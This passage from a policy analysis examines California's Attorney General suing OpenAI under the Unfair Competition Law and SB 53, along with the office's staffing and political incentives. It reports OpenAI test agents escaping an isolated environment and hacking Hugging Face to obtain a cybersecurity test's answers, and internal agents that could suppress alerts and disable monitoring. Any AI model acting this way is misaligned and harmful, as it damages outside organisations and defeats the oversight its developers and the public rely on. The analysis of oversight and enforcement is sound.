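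The coalition cited evidence from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who claimed that OpenAI had taken his money and then abandoned its nonprofit mission. A jury had rejected the suit the week before because Musk had filed too late. That verdict didn't settle whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, and it doesn't bind the state, which generally has ten years to bring a claim over a charity's assets. There is no public sign that Bonta reopened the agreement.

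### Two complaints under SB 53

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, gave Bonta an early chance to use SB 53. In February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect, the group accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that, under OpenAI's own safety framework, this rating required protections against the model acting against its instructions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

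OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the protections applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. Bonta's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation.

*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in September the Midas Project alleged at least three violations. In a new framework published in May, OpenAI had promised to give every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but published no tiers for any of them.

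OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied, pointing to evaluations under an older internal framework, which remained the basis for how it managed serious risks. Under that framework, it rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework doesn't assess loss of control, so the evaluations couldn't replace the missing tiers in that category.

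The September complaint looks easy to check because it depends on whether OpenAI published certain documents. A lawyer could compare the framework with the three reports in a day. OpenAI could dispute what its framework promised, and the most the state could win for three violations is $3 million. But only the Attorney General can seek that penalty.

The office did not publicly bring an SB 53 case after either complaint. It kept its Facebook investigation secret for more than a year, so its silence doesn't prove that it ignored the Midas Project. But by September it was openly investigating OpenAI over a different matter.

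### From the hack to the lawsuit

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI had been testing experimental models in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no damage to other models or data that its customers use.

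Other states reacted publicly before California did. In August a group of 15 states wrote to OpenAI to demand an explanation (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena. The same day, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted California to toughen the law, which the company had once opposed.

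Bonta's formal investigation became public in early September. He said that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. His office may have done a lot in those six weeks without announcing it, but no one outside the office can check his claim.

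| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident | 0 |
| 24 August | Alabama announces a subpoena | 34 |
| Early September | Bonta's formal investigation becomes public | About 45 |
| 30 September | Bonta serves a subpoena on OpenAI | 71 |
| 3 November | Bonta wins re-election | 105 |
| 12 November | Nonprofits sue five AI companies | 114 |
| 16 November | Bonta sues OpenAI | 118 |

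The problem grew while Bonta was investigating. In September the press reported that OpenAI's agents had also got into government websites in Australia and the United States. On 30 September OpenAI said it had sent notices to 100 outside organizations about misbehavior by its models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta served his subpoena that day and told a business conference that the AI companies were "a top priority for our office" and that it was "all hands on deck", Cheng reported.

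### What Bonta accuses OpenAI of

Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit company, OpenAI Group. His office alleges that while testing models it knew to be dangerous, OpenAI removed their safeguards and then failed to monitor them properly. In the weeks before the attack, the company allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

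Bonta claims in the lawsuit that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people when it promised that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. He also claims that the testing is a public nuisance because it endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

The claim about misleading promises looks stronger. OpenAI published many statements about its safeguards, and a court can compare them with what happened. The state doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money because of the statements.

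The nuisance claim depends more on whether the danger continues. The known damage at Hugging Face was limited, and OpenAI has since tightened its controls, so its lawyers can argue that there is no continuing danger for a court to stop. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Holtzclaw, 2026) describes more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more computing power for monitoring. Bonta's best answer is that the attack was one of many losses of control. Xinhua reports that OpenAI allegedly admitted more than 80 to his office and had publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

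The figure of 27 doesn't necessarily conflict with the notices to 100 organizations. One incident can affect several organizations, some notices may have concerned minor problems, and telling an affected company privately isn't the same as telling the public. But if Bonta is right, OpenAI left out roughly two-thirds of the incidents it knew about.

The Attorney General wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the alleged violations. He also wants separate civil penalties from each of the two defendants, which would raise the maximum for 80 violations from $200,000 to $400,000.

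### Is OpenAI right that Bonta singled it out?

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. According to Boone, he also said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident and had worked constructively with the Attorney General's office.

Four days before Bonta sued OpenAI, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and that another accessed Georgia's vote-count data without paying for it. Bonta had said in September that he was looking closely at Anthropic too, but he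 sued only OpenAI.

The reports about Anthropic's models are still much less serious than a coordinated, days-long attack on another company. Law offices normally start with the clearest case, and a win against OpenAI would probably make the other companies more careful. Anthropic pays for much of the campaign spending in favor of AI regulation, and one of its executives catered a fundraiser for Bonta, but these ties are a weak reason to suspect favoritism while the investigation of the industry is still open. The suspicion would become more reasonable if Bonta never acted on a comparable incident at Anthropic.

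### SB 53 and the employees

Bonta apparently didn't bring a separate claim under SB 53. The complaint's caption doesn't cite the law, and he seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation, not the $1 million SB 53 allows. He could still use a breach of SB 53 to show that OpenAI's conduct was "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. For instance, he alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 prohibits.

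The legislature wrote SB 53 for disasters, so the law fits the Hugging Face incident poorly. It treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and not if it happens in a test designed to produce such behavior. OpenAI could therefore argue that the act didn't require it to report the attack.

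There is no public evidence that an OpenAI employee gave Bonta information for the case. Most of the publicly known facts in the complaint came from Hugging Face, OpenAI's own reports and what OpenAI told the office. Bonta quotes current and former employees who wrote of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term, but their warning is about AI in general and doesn't describe anything that went wrong in a particular test.

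An OpenAI employee could have helped the office without anyone outside knowing, because the office would have good reasons to hide it. Some of Bonta's allegations, such as the one about an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety, sound like what an insider might say, but critics of OpenAI have also been saying the same things in public for years.

Around the time of the subpoena, OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them had been OpenAI's contact with the evaluators Redwood Research and METR during the review of the Hugging Face incident. Duball quotes OpenAI as saying the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Nobody has suggested that they went to Bonta. If they had, SB 53 might have protected them, but it doesn't protect reports to outside evaluators.

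### Leverage, evidence and alarm

The simplest explanation is that Bonta used whatever gave him the most power over OpenAI at the time. In 2025 he could hold up a restructuring on which billions of dollars in funding depended, so OpenAI had a strong reason to offer him concessions. By 2026 the restructuring was complete. OpenAI still wanted to avoid trouble before selling shares to the public, but it could sell them without his agreement. A lawsuit was one of the few ways left to force the company to change, so the suit doesn't necessarily mean he had become more hostile to it.

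This explains why Bonta bargained in 2025 better than it explains when he sued. He had lost most of his leverage by the end of October 2025, yet he brought no public case against OpenAI for more than a year afterward. The evidence changed in July 2026. In 2025 the petitioners mostly feared what a badly controlled company might do with its assets and technology. After the Hugging Face incident, there was a victim outside OpenAI, an attack that the company admitted, and a growing list of similar failures.

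The public was also much more worried by then, and the effects of alarm and evidence are hard to separate when both come from the same event. The Midas Project's complaints help a little, because they offered fairly simple evidence of a violation but never became a big public issue, and no public action followed. That suggests evidence alone wasn't enough. But a missing risk tier is much less serious than a cyberattack, so an Attorney General who cared only about safety might have made the same choice.

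Public alarm alone wasn't enough to make Bonta sue either. In 2025 many people were upset about chatbots and teenage suicide, and he responded with a letter and negotiations. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman over ChatGPT on 1 June 2026, in a complaint that also claimed public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At least eight other states had sued over harm from the chatbot by the time Bonta filed his case about the hack. If he had simply wanted a popular fight with OpenAI, a case about protecting children would have been easier to explain to voters.

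### Did he wait until after the election?

Bonta sued 13 days after winning another term, so he may have waited until the election was over. He might not have wanted to anger rich technology donors in the last weeks of the campaign, or to look as if he were suing to win votes.

But Bonta made his investigation public before the election. He announced it in September, called AI a top priority on 30 September and publicized the subpoena the next day, almost five weeks before the vote. A donor who cared about OpenAI would have seen the risk of a lawsuit by then. Bonta also doesn't seem to avoid big cases before elections. He sued Amazon eight weeks before the 2022 vote and announced the Meta settlement ten weeks before the 2026 vote.

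Chance could fairly easily explain the date of the suit. If the office, after serving the subpoena, was equally likely to sue on any day from 1 October to 31 December, the chance of it suing in the 13 days after the election was 13 in 92, or about 14 per cent. A suit just before the election would also have looked political, and the chance of suing within 13 days of the election on either side was about 29 per cent.

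Another reason for the delay is that Bonta's lawyers were apparently still adding material to the complaint around election day, judging by Boone's account of two passages in it. One cites a report from early October, in which OpenAI said that some agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The other cites research that the company published about a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. The lawyers could have added these passages to a complaint that was nearly ready, so the office may still have waited a short time for the election to pass. But the election probably delayed the suit by a few weeks at most, and probably didn't affect the decision to sue.

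### Pressure from other states and from his own agreement

California appears to have been the first state to sue OpenAI over the hack, as Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) notes, citing the BBC, although Alabama had issued its subpoena 37 days before Bonta issued his. The other states' actions made his decision to sue easier. Because 15 states had already demanded answers and the press was reporting a federal investigation, a suit by California was less likely to look like an attack by one ambitious politician on a local company.

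They also made inaction more embarrassing. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so it would have looked odd if Alabama's attorney general had pursued the company harder than California's did. The nonprofits' suit added to this pressure because its lead lawyer was Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. But Bonta sued only four days later, which is too little time to prepare a case like his, so the nonprofits' suit could have affected little more than his filing date.

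Bonta had more to be embarrassed about than other attorneys general, because he had approved OpenAI's safety arrangements himself. Shopifreaks mentioned in its headline that he was investigating the company a year after clearing its restructuring. The agreement's most impressive term gave OpenAI's safety committee the power to stop the release of a dangerous model. That power was little help here, because the agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, before anyone had decided to release the models behind them.

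Bonta named as a defendant the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose control of the company he had insisted on, but his two legal claims don't depend on the agreement. He may have thought that the Unfair Competition Law gave him better remedies, or that OpenAI hadn't clearly broken any of the agreement's terms. A claim based on the agreement would also have invited people to ask why he had trusted it, which a politician might well prefer to avoid. The legal reasons are enough to explain his choice, though.

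### How hard did he try to get OpenAI's cooperation?

Bonta says OpenAI left him little choice. He accuses the company of stonewalling and of refusing to give details about all the incidents it knew of. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) treats this as a central accusation in the case, alongside the lack of safeguards. OpenAI says it engaged constructively. Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing the subpoenas and OpenAI's answers.

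Bonta gave OpenAI much less time than the office had given Facebook. He sued 47 days after serving the September subpoena, while Xavier Becerra waited more than a year before asking a court to make Facebook comply. Becerra asked only for documents, and Bonta could have taken the same cheaper, less hostile step. But a court enforcing a subpoena can't order a company to improve its testing, and the state can also demand documents in a lawsuit. Waiting 47 days was reasonable if Bonta believed that another attack could happen at any time, but rather short if he mainly wanted the documents.

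OpenAI had cooperated to some extent. It told the office about more than 80 incidents, the most damaging number in the complaint, and Bonta then used that figure to argue that the company's public disclosures were misleading. Lawyers for other AI companies will have noticed. They may conclude that their clients should publish more, so that a prosecutor can't point to a gap between what they know and what they disclose, or that they should tell the Attorney General as little as they can.

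Failed cooperation and the loss of leverage overlap as explanations. In 2025 OpenAI had to satisfy Bonta before it could restructure, so it benefited from being helpful. In 2026 anything it gave him could become evidence against it, and he had no approval to offer in return. That change would probably have made OpenAI less cooperative even if nobody at the company had become more hostile to him.

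The Hugging Face incident seems to have mattered most. Without it, Bonta would probably have kept watching OpenAI under the 2025 agreement, as he did after the Midas Project's complaint in February and the petitioners' letter in May. OpenAI's thin answers then gave him a reason to sue quickly, and the other states and the election made suing safer.

### Since the suit

Bonta has publicized the case since he filed it. At a press conference on the day of the filing, he said that AI tools have "enormous potential" and warned that agents could hack into the power grid. On 22 November he wrote in his weekly newsletter that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety" and "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

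OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered in court by early December, but a defendant in a California civil case normally has 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint. It will probably start by asking the judge to dismiss some or all of the claims, and the nuisance claim is the most likely target.

The nonprofits' case is in the same court and uses the same law, so a ruling in either could affect the other. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have to show that they lost money or property through the company's conduct, but Bonta doesn't have to show that anyone did. If the court dismisses the nonprofits' suit because they can't show such a loss, it could still decide in Bonta's whether California's older laws apply to how a company trains and tests its models.

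## What happens if the Attorney General does nothing?

An Attorney General who does not act on an insider's warning will usually face no consequences, at least for a while. Few people outside the office will know about the warning, and a court is unlikely to order him to investigate or sue. A judge could probably enforce only the few things the law says he "shall" do, such as referring a hotline call to the right authority.

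The Attorney General's biggest risk in doing nothing is that the reported harm occurs and someone proves his office knew about the danger. The engineer who called the hotline can keep a record of the call. This risk gives even a timid Attorney General a reason to open a file and send the company a few questions, but not to start an expensive fight.

### The lawyers who read the warning

Career lawyers will probably be the first to see a warning. Nearly everyone at California's Department of Justice belongs to the civil service, so after probation the department can dismiss them only for cause, and they can appeal to the State Personnel Board. The department has 6,093 positions, and the state constitution lets the Attorney General pick only about eight people outside that system.

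Rob Bonta can't easily fire a lawyer who keeps arguing for an investigation, but the lawyer can't open one alone. State law gives the subpoena power to the head of the department, who may delegate it to his officers, and the office files its lawsuits in the Attorney General's name. A proposal to sue would normally go through several supervisors to the chief of the Public Rights Division, which handles consumer protection and charities, and then to Bonta's appointees. The office doesn't seem to publish rules on who must approve what, but a suit against a company like OpenAI would surely reach Bonta.

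A hotline call might not reach the Attorney General. A supervisor with too many cases could set it aside without telling him, so the office can do nothing even if he never made a decision.

Career lawyers make it harder to suppress a strong case, but they can't bring one that their superiors don't want. Civil service rules protect a lawyer's job but not her assignments, and she generally can't tell a reporter that she disagrees with a decision because she must keep her client's confidences. She can argue, ask for a transfer, resign, or leave a memo in the file, which the next Attorney General will inherit in January 2031.

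### How many people work on AI

The department has very few people for this work. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026) lists the governor's proposal for eight positions and $2.2 million in 2026–27 to implement SB 53. The eight positions are about one in every 760 at the department. The California Assembly's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* supported the request in full.

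The budget year began on 1 July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect. The department had told legislators that it needed new money to implement the law, according to an August 2025 analysis by the Assembly's appropriations committee. It probably had no staff hired for SB 53 when the Midas Project filed its first complaint against OpenAI in February, which may help explain why no public action followed.

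The eight positions won't all go to lawyers. The department's 2025 estimate, also for eight, included analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. The bill at that time would have required the office to review companies' incident reports and receive summaries of independent audits. The final law sent the incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services and dropped the audit requirement, but the request stayed at eight, so the staff may have more time to investigate than the department first expected.

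The department's request for a unit to pursue illegal online gambling gives a rough idea of how many cases the SB 53 staff could handle. It asked for two lawyers and a secretary, and expected them to litigate one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. If half of the SB 53 staff are lawyers, they could run perhaps two to four cases of that size at a time. The OpenAI complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta. A second serious warning in 2027 would have to compete with that case for the few people who understand the technology.

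Legislators have considered a much bigger team. SB 69, a 2025 bill, would have required the department to build its own AI expertise and report on that work every year. The department estimated that this would take 28 staff and $7 million a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025), and the bill died in that committee. Bonta has since started something similar without being told to. In February 2026 he said he was building an AI accountability program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), but it isn't clear how many people work in it.

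The Attorney General has asked for more staff in other areas. In May 2026 his department requested 16 temporary positions for antitrust cases, rising to 34 the next year, Eichelberger (2026) reported. The department said it needed them because federal antitrust enforcement had declined. It could have made a similar argument about AI, where no federal agency is clearly in charge.

The office is also short of money partly because the state borrowed $280 million over two years from the fund that holds the office's share of consumer penalties. The Senate committee's agenda shows the fund's balance falling from $216 million in 2024–25 to a projected $1.9 million in 2026–27. An Attorney General who says he can't afford another big case may be telling the truth, and an outsider would find it hard to prove otherwise.

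### What the annual summary will show

SB 53 requires the Attorney General to produce a yearly summary of covered employees' reports "beginning January 1, 2027". He does not seem to have published one early. The wording may allow him to publish the first one later in 2027, because the Legislature used the stricter phrase "on or before January 1, 2027" for a different report in the same act.

The summary will cover only reports that the Attorney General has "reviewed", and the act doesn't require him to review any, so the summary can leave out a warning that nobody in his office reads. It can also leave out warnings from employees who don't count as "covered", even when those employees report a clear violation of SB 53.

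The Attorney General must anonymize and aggregate the information and remove anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or an employee's confidentiality. He doesn't have to say what he did about any report. A single sentence such as "The office reviewed seven reports, four of them about loss of control" might satisfy the act.

Even that sentence would let a legislator ask why seven reports had led to no public investigation. She could also compare it with the Office of Emergency Services' yearly summary of the incidents that companies reported. If employees had reported four dangers and the companies had reported no incidents, someone should look into the difference. If the Attorney General's summary showed no employee reports, it would be harder to interpret, because employees might have stayed silent or the Attorney General's office might not have reviewed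 what they sent.

The summary goes to the Legislature and the governor. Voters will probably be able to read it too, since reports to the Legislature normally become public, but it comes too late for them to hold it against Bonta in a race for Attorney General. Four summaries should be out by the November 2030 election for that office, but he can't run in it. At best, the summary will show only in outline that the Attorney General hasn't acted.

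### Legislators and reporters

Legislators can call the department's officials to a hearing, but they haven't used their best opportunity to ask about SB 53. The agenda for a Senate budget hearing in March 2026 scheduled officials to answer questions about firearms, online gambling and lawsuits against the federal government, but listed the SB 53 positions among the items that nobody would present. The Assembly's budget plan attached reporting conditions to one of the department's firearms accounts, but none to the SB 53 positions.

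The law was still new, and legislators had little to ask about before the Hugging Face incident. They could now require the Attorney General's office to report how many warnings it received, how many it investigated and how long each investigation took, but they couldn't order it to sue. Their main sanction is cutting its budget, which would leave it even less able to act. Most of them also belong to Bonta's party, so they may not want to embarrass him.

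Reporters have found it easier to notice inaction when other states were acting, as in 2019, when California stayed out of their investigation of Google. Even then, Attorney General Xavier Becerra was criticized but didn't act quickly. With an ignored hotline call, reporters have no action by other states to compare it to. They would normally have to hear about the call from the engineer who made it, and SB 53 doesn't protect employees who take a warning to the press.

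### Who else can act on the same facts?

Other people can go to court without the Attorney General's permission, though none of them can do everything he can.

| Who | What they can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| District attorneys and some city attorneys | Seek penalties and court orders under the Unfair Competition Law | Seek SB 53 penalties or supervise OpenAI's charity |
| Employees | Sue over retaliation | Make the company fix the danger |
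| Private groups | Ask a court to stop an unfair practice | Collect civil penalties or demand documents before suing |
| California's privacy agency | Fine companies for misusing personal information | Act on dangers that don't involve personal information |

Local prosecutors are the closest substitute for the Attorney General. Any district attorney can sue under the Unfair Competition Law, as can the city attorneys of Los Angeles, San Diego, San José and San Francisco. In 2020 the California Supreme Court held, in a case against Abbott Laboratories, that a district attorney can seek penalties for violations outside his own county, so a local prosecutor could bring a case nearly as large as the state's. Local officials can also bring public nuisance cases.

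In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 websites that used AI to make fake nude images of real people. The city also has a financial reason to sue, because it keeps the whole penalty when its city attorney wins an Unfair Competition Law case. But those websites were small and had no local political support, while OpenAI and Anthropic are major employers in San Francisco. Chiu is also elected, so he faces many of the same pressures as Bonta, in a much smaller economy.

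A local office would also struggle to get the facts. OpenAI allegedly gave the state's lawyers little in response to their subpoenas, and a county with fewer lawyers could expect at least as much resistance. San Francisco can't solve this by writing its own safety rules, because SB 53 overrides local laws adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

Still, the possibility of a local suit is probably the strongest outside pressure on an Attorney General who knows that a local prosecutor has the same evidence. If San Francisco sued first and won, he would have to explain why he hadn't. This pressure exists only if the engineer has told both offices or the story has become public.

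An employee's lawsuit could incidentally reveal that the Attorney General ignored a warning. If the company fired the engineer for calling the hotline, she could ask a judge for a temporary order protecting her while the case continued. SB 53 requires the judge to consider whether the firing would deter other employees from speaking up, and the company can't suspend the order by appealing. Her complaint would normally be public and would probably state when she warned the Attorney General and what she said, so anyone could see how long he had waited. But she could sue only if the company retaliated, and even then it might settle quickly or send the dispute to private arbitration.

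Private groups have already tried to act for the public. Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued on 12 November 2026 to block further development of the most advanced AI models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. A major obstacle for them is that private plaintiffs must have lost money or property to sue under the Unfair Competition Law. Voters added this requirement in 2004 through Proposition 64, after complaints about lawyers who used the law to extract settlements from small businesses.

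Nonprofits have one way around that problem. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association had spent staff time responding to Aetna's policy. An AI safety group could similarly argue that it had spent staff time responding to a company's dangerous testing. It would still need evidence, but it can't demand documents from the company until it has sued, and it can't get an employee's report from the Attorney General.

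The nonprofits' suit is too broad to replace a case about a particular warning. A judge will be very reluctant to stop a whole kind of research at five companies. A narrower suit over one false safety promise might do better, but the group bringing it would have to know that the promise was false.

OpenAI's nonprofit is even harder for outsiders to challenge in court. Its directors can sue over misuse of its assets, but members of the public generally need the Attorney General's permission to sue on its behalf. He can therefore decline to act and also refuse to let them sue.

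### Would an appointed enforcer do better?

California has an appointed enforcer that can be compared with Bonta, who is elected. In 2020 voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency, which shares responsibility for the state's main consumer privacy law with the Attorney General. A five-member board runs the agency and hires its executive director. The governor appoints the chair and one other member, and the Attorney General, the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly appoint one each.

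The board members don't face voters, but they aren't very independent of politicians, because whoever appointed them can remove them at any time. In April 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom urged the agency to scale back its proposed rules on automated decisions, which businesses had said would be too expensive. The board then narrowed the rules considerably. The arguments may have persuaded it, but concern about its appointers can also make an agency as cautious as a politician worried about donors.

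The agency's enforcement record is modest too. It gained the power to enforce the privacy law in July 2023 and announced its first fine against a company under that law, Honda, in March 2025. The table compares some of the best-known cases the two enforcers brought under the law up to the end of 2025.

| Enforcer | Company | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Sephora | 2022 | $1.2 million |
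| Attorney General | DoorDash | 2024 | $375,000 |
| Attorney General | Healthline | 2025 | $1.55 million |
| Privacy agency | Honda | 2025 | $632,500 |
| Privacy agency | Todd Snyder | 2025 | $345,178 |
| Privacy agency | Tractor Supply | 2025 | $1.35 million |

The agency also fined small data brokers, mostly for failing to register, so it was fairly active for a new organization. But its main targets in those years were a carmaker, a clothing brand and a farm supply chain. Bonta's targets included DoorDash and Healthline, both based in San Francisco, and he reached his $93 million settlement with Google under other laws. Being insulated from elections seems to have led the agency to bring more small cases, without making it more willing to confront large technology companies.

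This fits the research that found elected securities enforcers more active than appointed ones, but it is a weak test of that finding. The agency is young and has far fewer staff than the Department of Justice. The Attorney General can also make the agency pause a case so that he can pursue it himself, which gives the agency a reason to avoid the cases he is most likely to want.

When someone files a sworn complaint, the agency must tell that person in writing what it has done or plans to do and why, even if it decides to do nothing. SB 53 gives the safety engineer no right to such a letter from the Attorney General. A letter wouldn't force Bonta to sue, but he would have to give a reason he was willing to defend, and she could show the letter to a legislator or a local prosecutor.

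## How would these pressures bear on an allegation against a company's leaders?

Suppose an employee of a frontier AI company tells the Attorney General's office in confidence that a few executives are secretly using an unreleased model to gain power for themselves. She says they have used it to break into directors' personal email to find damaging material and to plan how to take control of the board. She has seen some of the model's output but has no copies. The case is invented, and there is no public evidence that executives at any AI company have done this.

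The allegation is more serious because the model is unreleased. In its complaint against OpenAI, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI is developing models "drastically more advanced" than those on the market. Executives who misused such a model would have a more capable tool than any available to their targets or the state.

### Does the law cover her report?

SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic risk probably doesn't cover this allegation, because the executives are directing the model and the law leaves out cyberattacks and crimes that a person directs. A lawyer could argue that the model is evading its developer's control, since the board doesn't know what the model is doing, but the model is obeying the executives, who are also its users. The plot might also fall below the law's threshold for deaths and damage.

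The employee is in a stronger position if she reports a violation of the law. Breaking into someone's email is a crime, and the company may also have made false public statements about how it controls its models. The hotline suits her report because, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it covers a company's breach of its fiduciary duty to shareholders, investors or employees.

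She doesn't need to prove any of this to be protected under SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI explains that an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe what she reports. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, overstated the burden when she told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee who reports a future danger needs "a crystal ball" to show how much damage it would cause. But the institute also worries that the law's high threshold will discourage people from reporting.

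Reporting inside the company would be risky because the accused executives might find out. Large developers must tell their officers and directors about internal disclosures every quarter, though they needn't tell an officer or director accused in a disclosure, as Tech Policy Press notes. But according to the Institute for Law & AI, SB 53 doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous employee, and it doesn't say who must run the internal channel.

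Companies have the means to look for an employee who makes such an allegation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company employees who raise concerns, describes a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security team built with access to staff messages, email and documents. The team used it to work out which employees had seen information that later appeared in the press.

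### How does this differ from the Hugging Face incident?

OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face incident, and the victim had its own records. In the hypothetical case, the main evidence is inside the company, and the accused executives may control it. A subpoena would warn them, and they could influence the company's response. Bonta says OpenAI gave his office little beyond public material even about an attack it had admitted, so he could expect even less help with an accusation against its leaders.

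The employee also accuses particular people. If she is wrong, a public suit could ruin an innocent executive's career, and a rich executive can pay for a long fight to clear their name. If she is right, the Attorney General could gain more than he would from an ordinary corporate case because, in Judge Jed Rakoff's view, convicting a prominent executive can make a prosecutor's career.

The executives may also not yet have harmed anyone outside the company. Researchers disagree about whether voters reward officials for preventing harm. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. Malhotra later wrote in Good Authority that the preparation was highly effective at reducing damage from future disasters.

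*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2026) challenges that view. It reports strong public support for prevention and for candidates who pursue it, even when prevention means higher taxes or less money for relief. It also finds signs of the same preference in election results.

*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) uses a formal model to show that even fully rational voters who want prevention can re-elect politicians who do too little of it, because politicians know their own motives and voters don't. Voters would have a similar problem with a suit over a plot that had hurt nobody, since they couldn't easily tell whether the Attorney General was protecting them or looking for attention.

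Disaster spending also differs from the invented case because voters can usually see a flood wall. If the Attorney General quietly confronted the company and the executives resigned "for personal reasons", he might have stopped something terrible without voters knowing. He could earn public credit only by making the allegation public, which would also be his riskiest choice.

### A simple model of the decision

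The political side of this decision fits into two formulas:

**Value of acting = (p × C) − ((1 − p) × D) − S − H**

**Expected blame for ignoring the report = p × x × B**

A purely political Attorney General would act when the value of acting, plus the blame he avoids, is above zero. The table defines the terms and gives illustrative numbers, on a scale where the credit for a successful public suit before an election is 100. Nobody has measured these quantities, so only their relative sizes matter.

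| Term | Meaning | Quiet inquiry | Public suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the claim is borne out | Varies | Varies |
| C | Political credit if it is | 20 | 100 |
| D | Political damage if it isn't | 5 | 120 |
| S | Cost in staff | 3 | 20 |
| H | Hostility from industry or allies | 2 | 30 |
| x | If the claim is true, the chance that the public learns this and learns that the office ignored it | Varies | Varies |
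| B | Blame if the public does learn this | 150 | 150 |

A failed suit hurts the Attorney General politically more than a successful one helps, because the suit names people who may be innocent. A suit also fails if the claim is true but the state can't prove it. A quiet inquiry brings little political credit or damage because few people would hear of it, but a successful one still earns some credit, since the Attorney General could announce the result or use it in a settlement.

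How much hostility the Attorney General faced from the industry would depend on which company's leaders were accused. Jenkins reported that by August 2026, AI-focused political committees had raised $107 million for federal races and spent $55.5 million, so the industry still had plenty to spend against a politician. Some of that money belonged to groups that favor regulation and might support him, though perhaps not in a case against the leaders of Anthropic, which is a major funder of those groups.

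The formulas also show how likely the claim has to be before acting is worthwhile. Setting the total to zero and solving for p gives:

**Break-even p = (D + S + H) ÷ (C + D + xB)**

If x is 20 per cent, the break-even chance is 68 per cent (170 ÷ 250) for a public suit and about 18 per cent (10 ÷ 55) for a quiet inquiry. An Attorney General who thinks only about politics therefore needs to be fairly sure before he sues, but can justify a quiet inquiry into a claim he thinks is probably false.

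### Three versions of the report

The next table applies the formulas to the allegation in three situations. Ignoring the report scores zero, so a positive number means acting is better for the Attorney General's career.

| Situation | p | x | Quiet inquiry | Public suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorroborated report, six months before an election | 10% | 20% | −4.5 | −145 |
| The same report after it reaches the press | 20% | 75% | +17.5 | −103.5 |
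| Documents received just after re-election | 60% | One in three | +35 | +19 |

For the suit after re-election, the table sets credit at 80, damage at 60 and hostility at 15, because the next race is years away and voters and donors may forget. Blame stays at 150 because it would come with the harm, which could happen just before that race.

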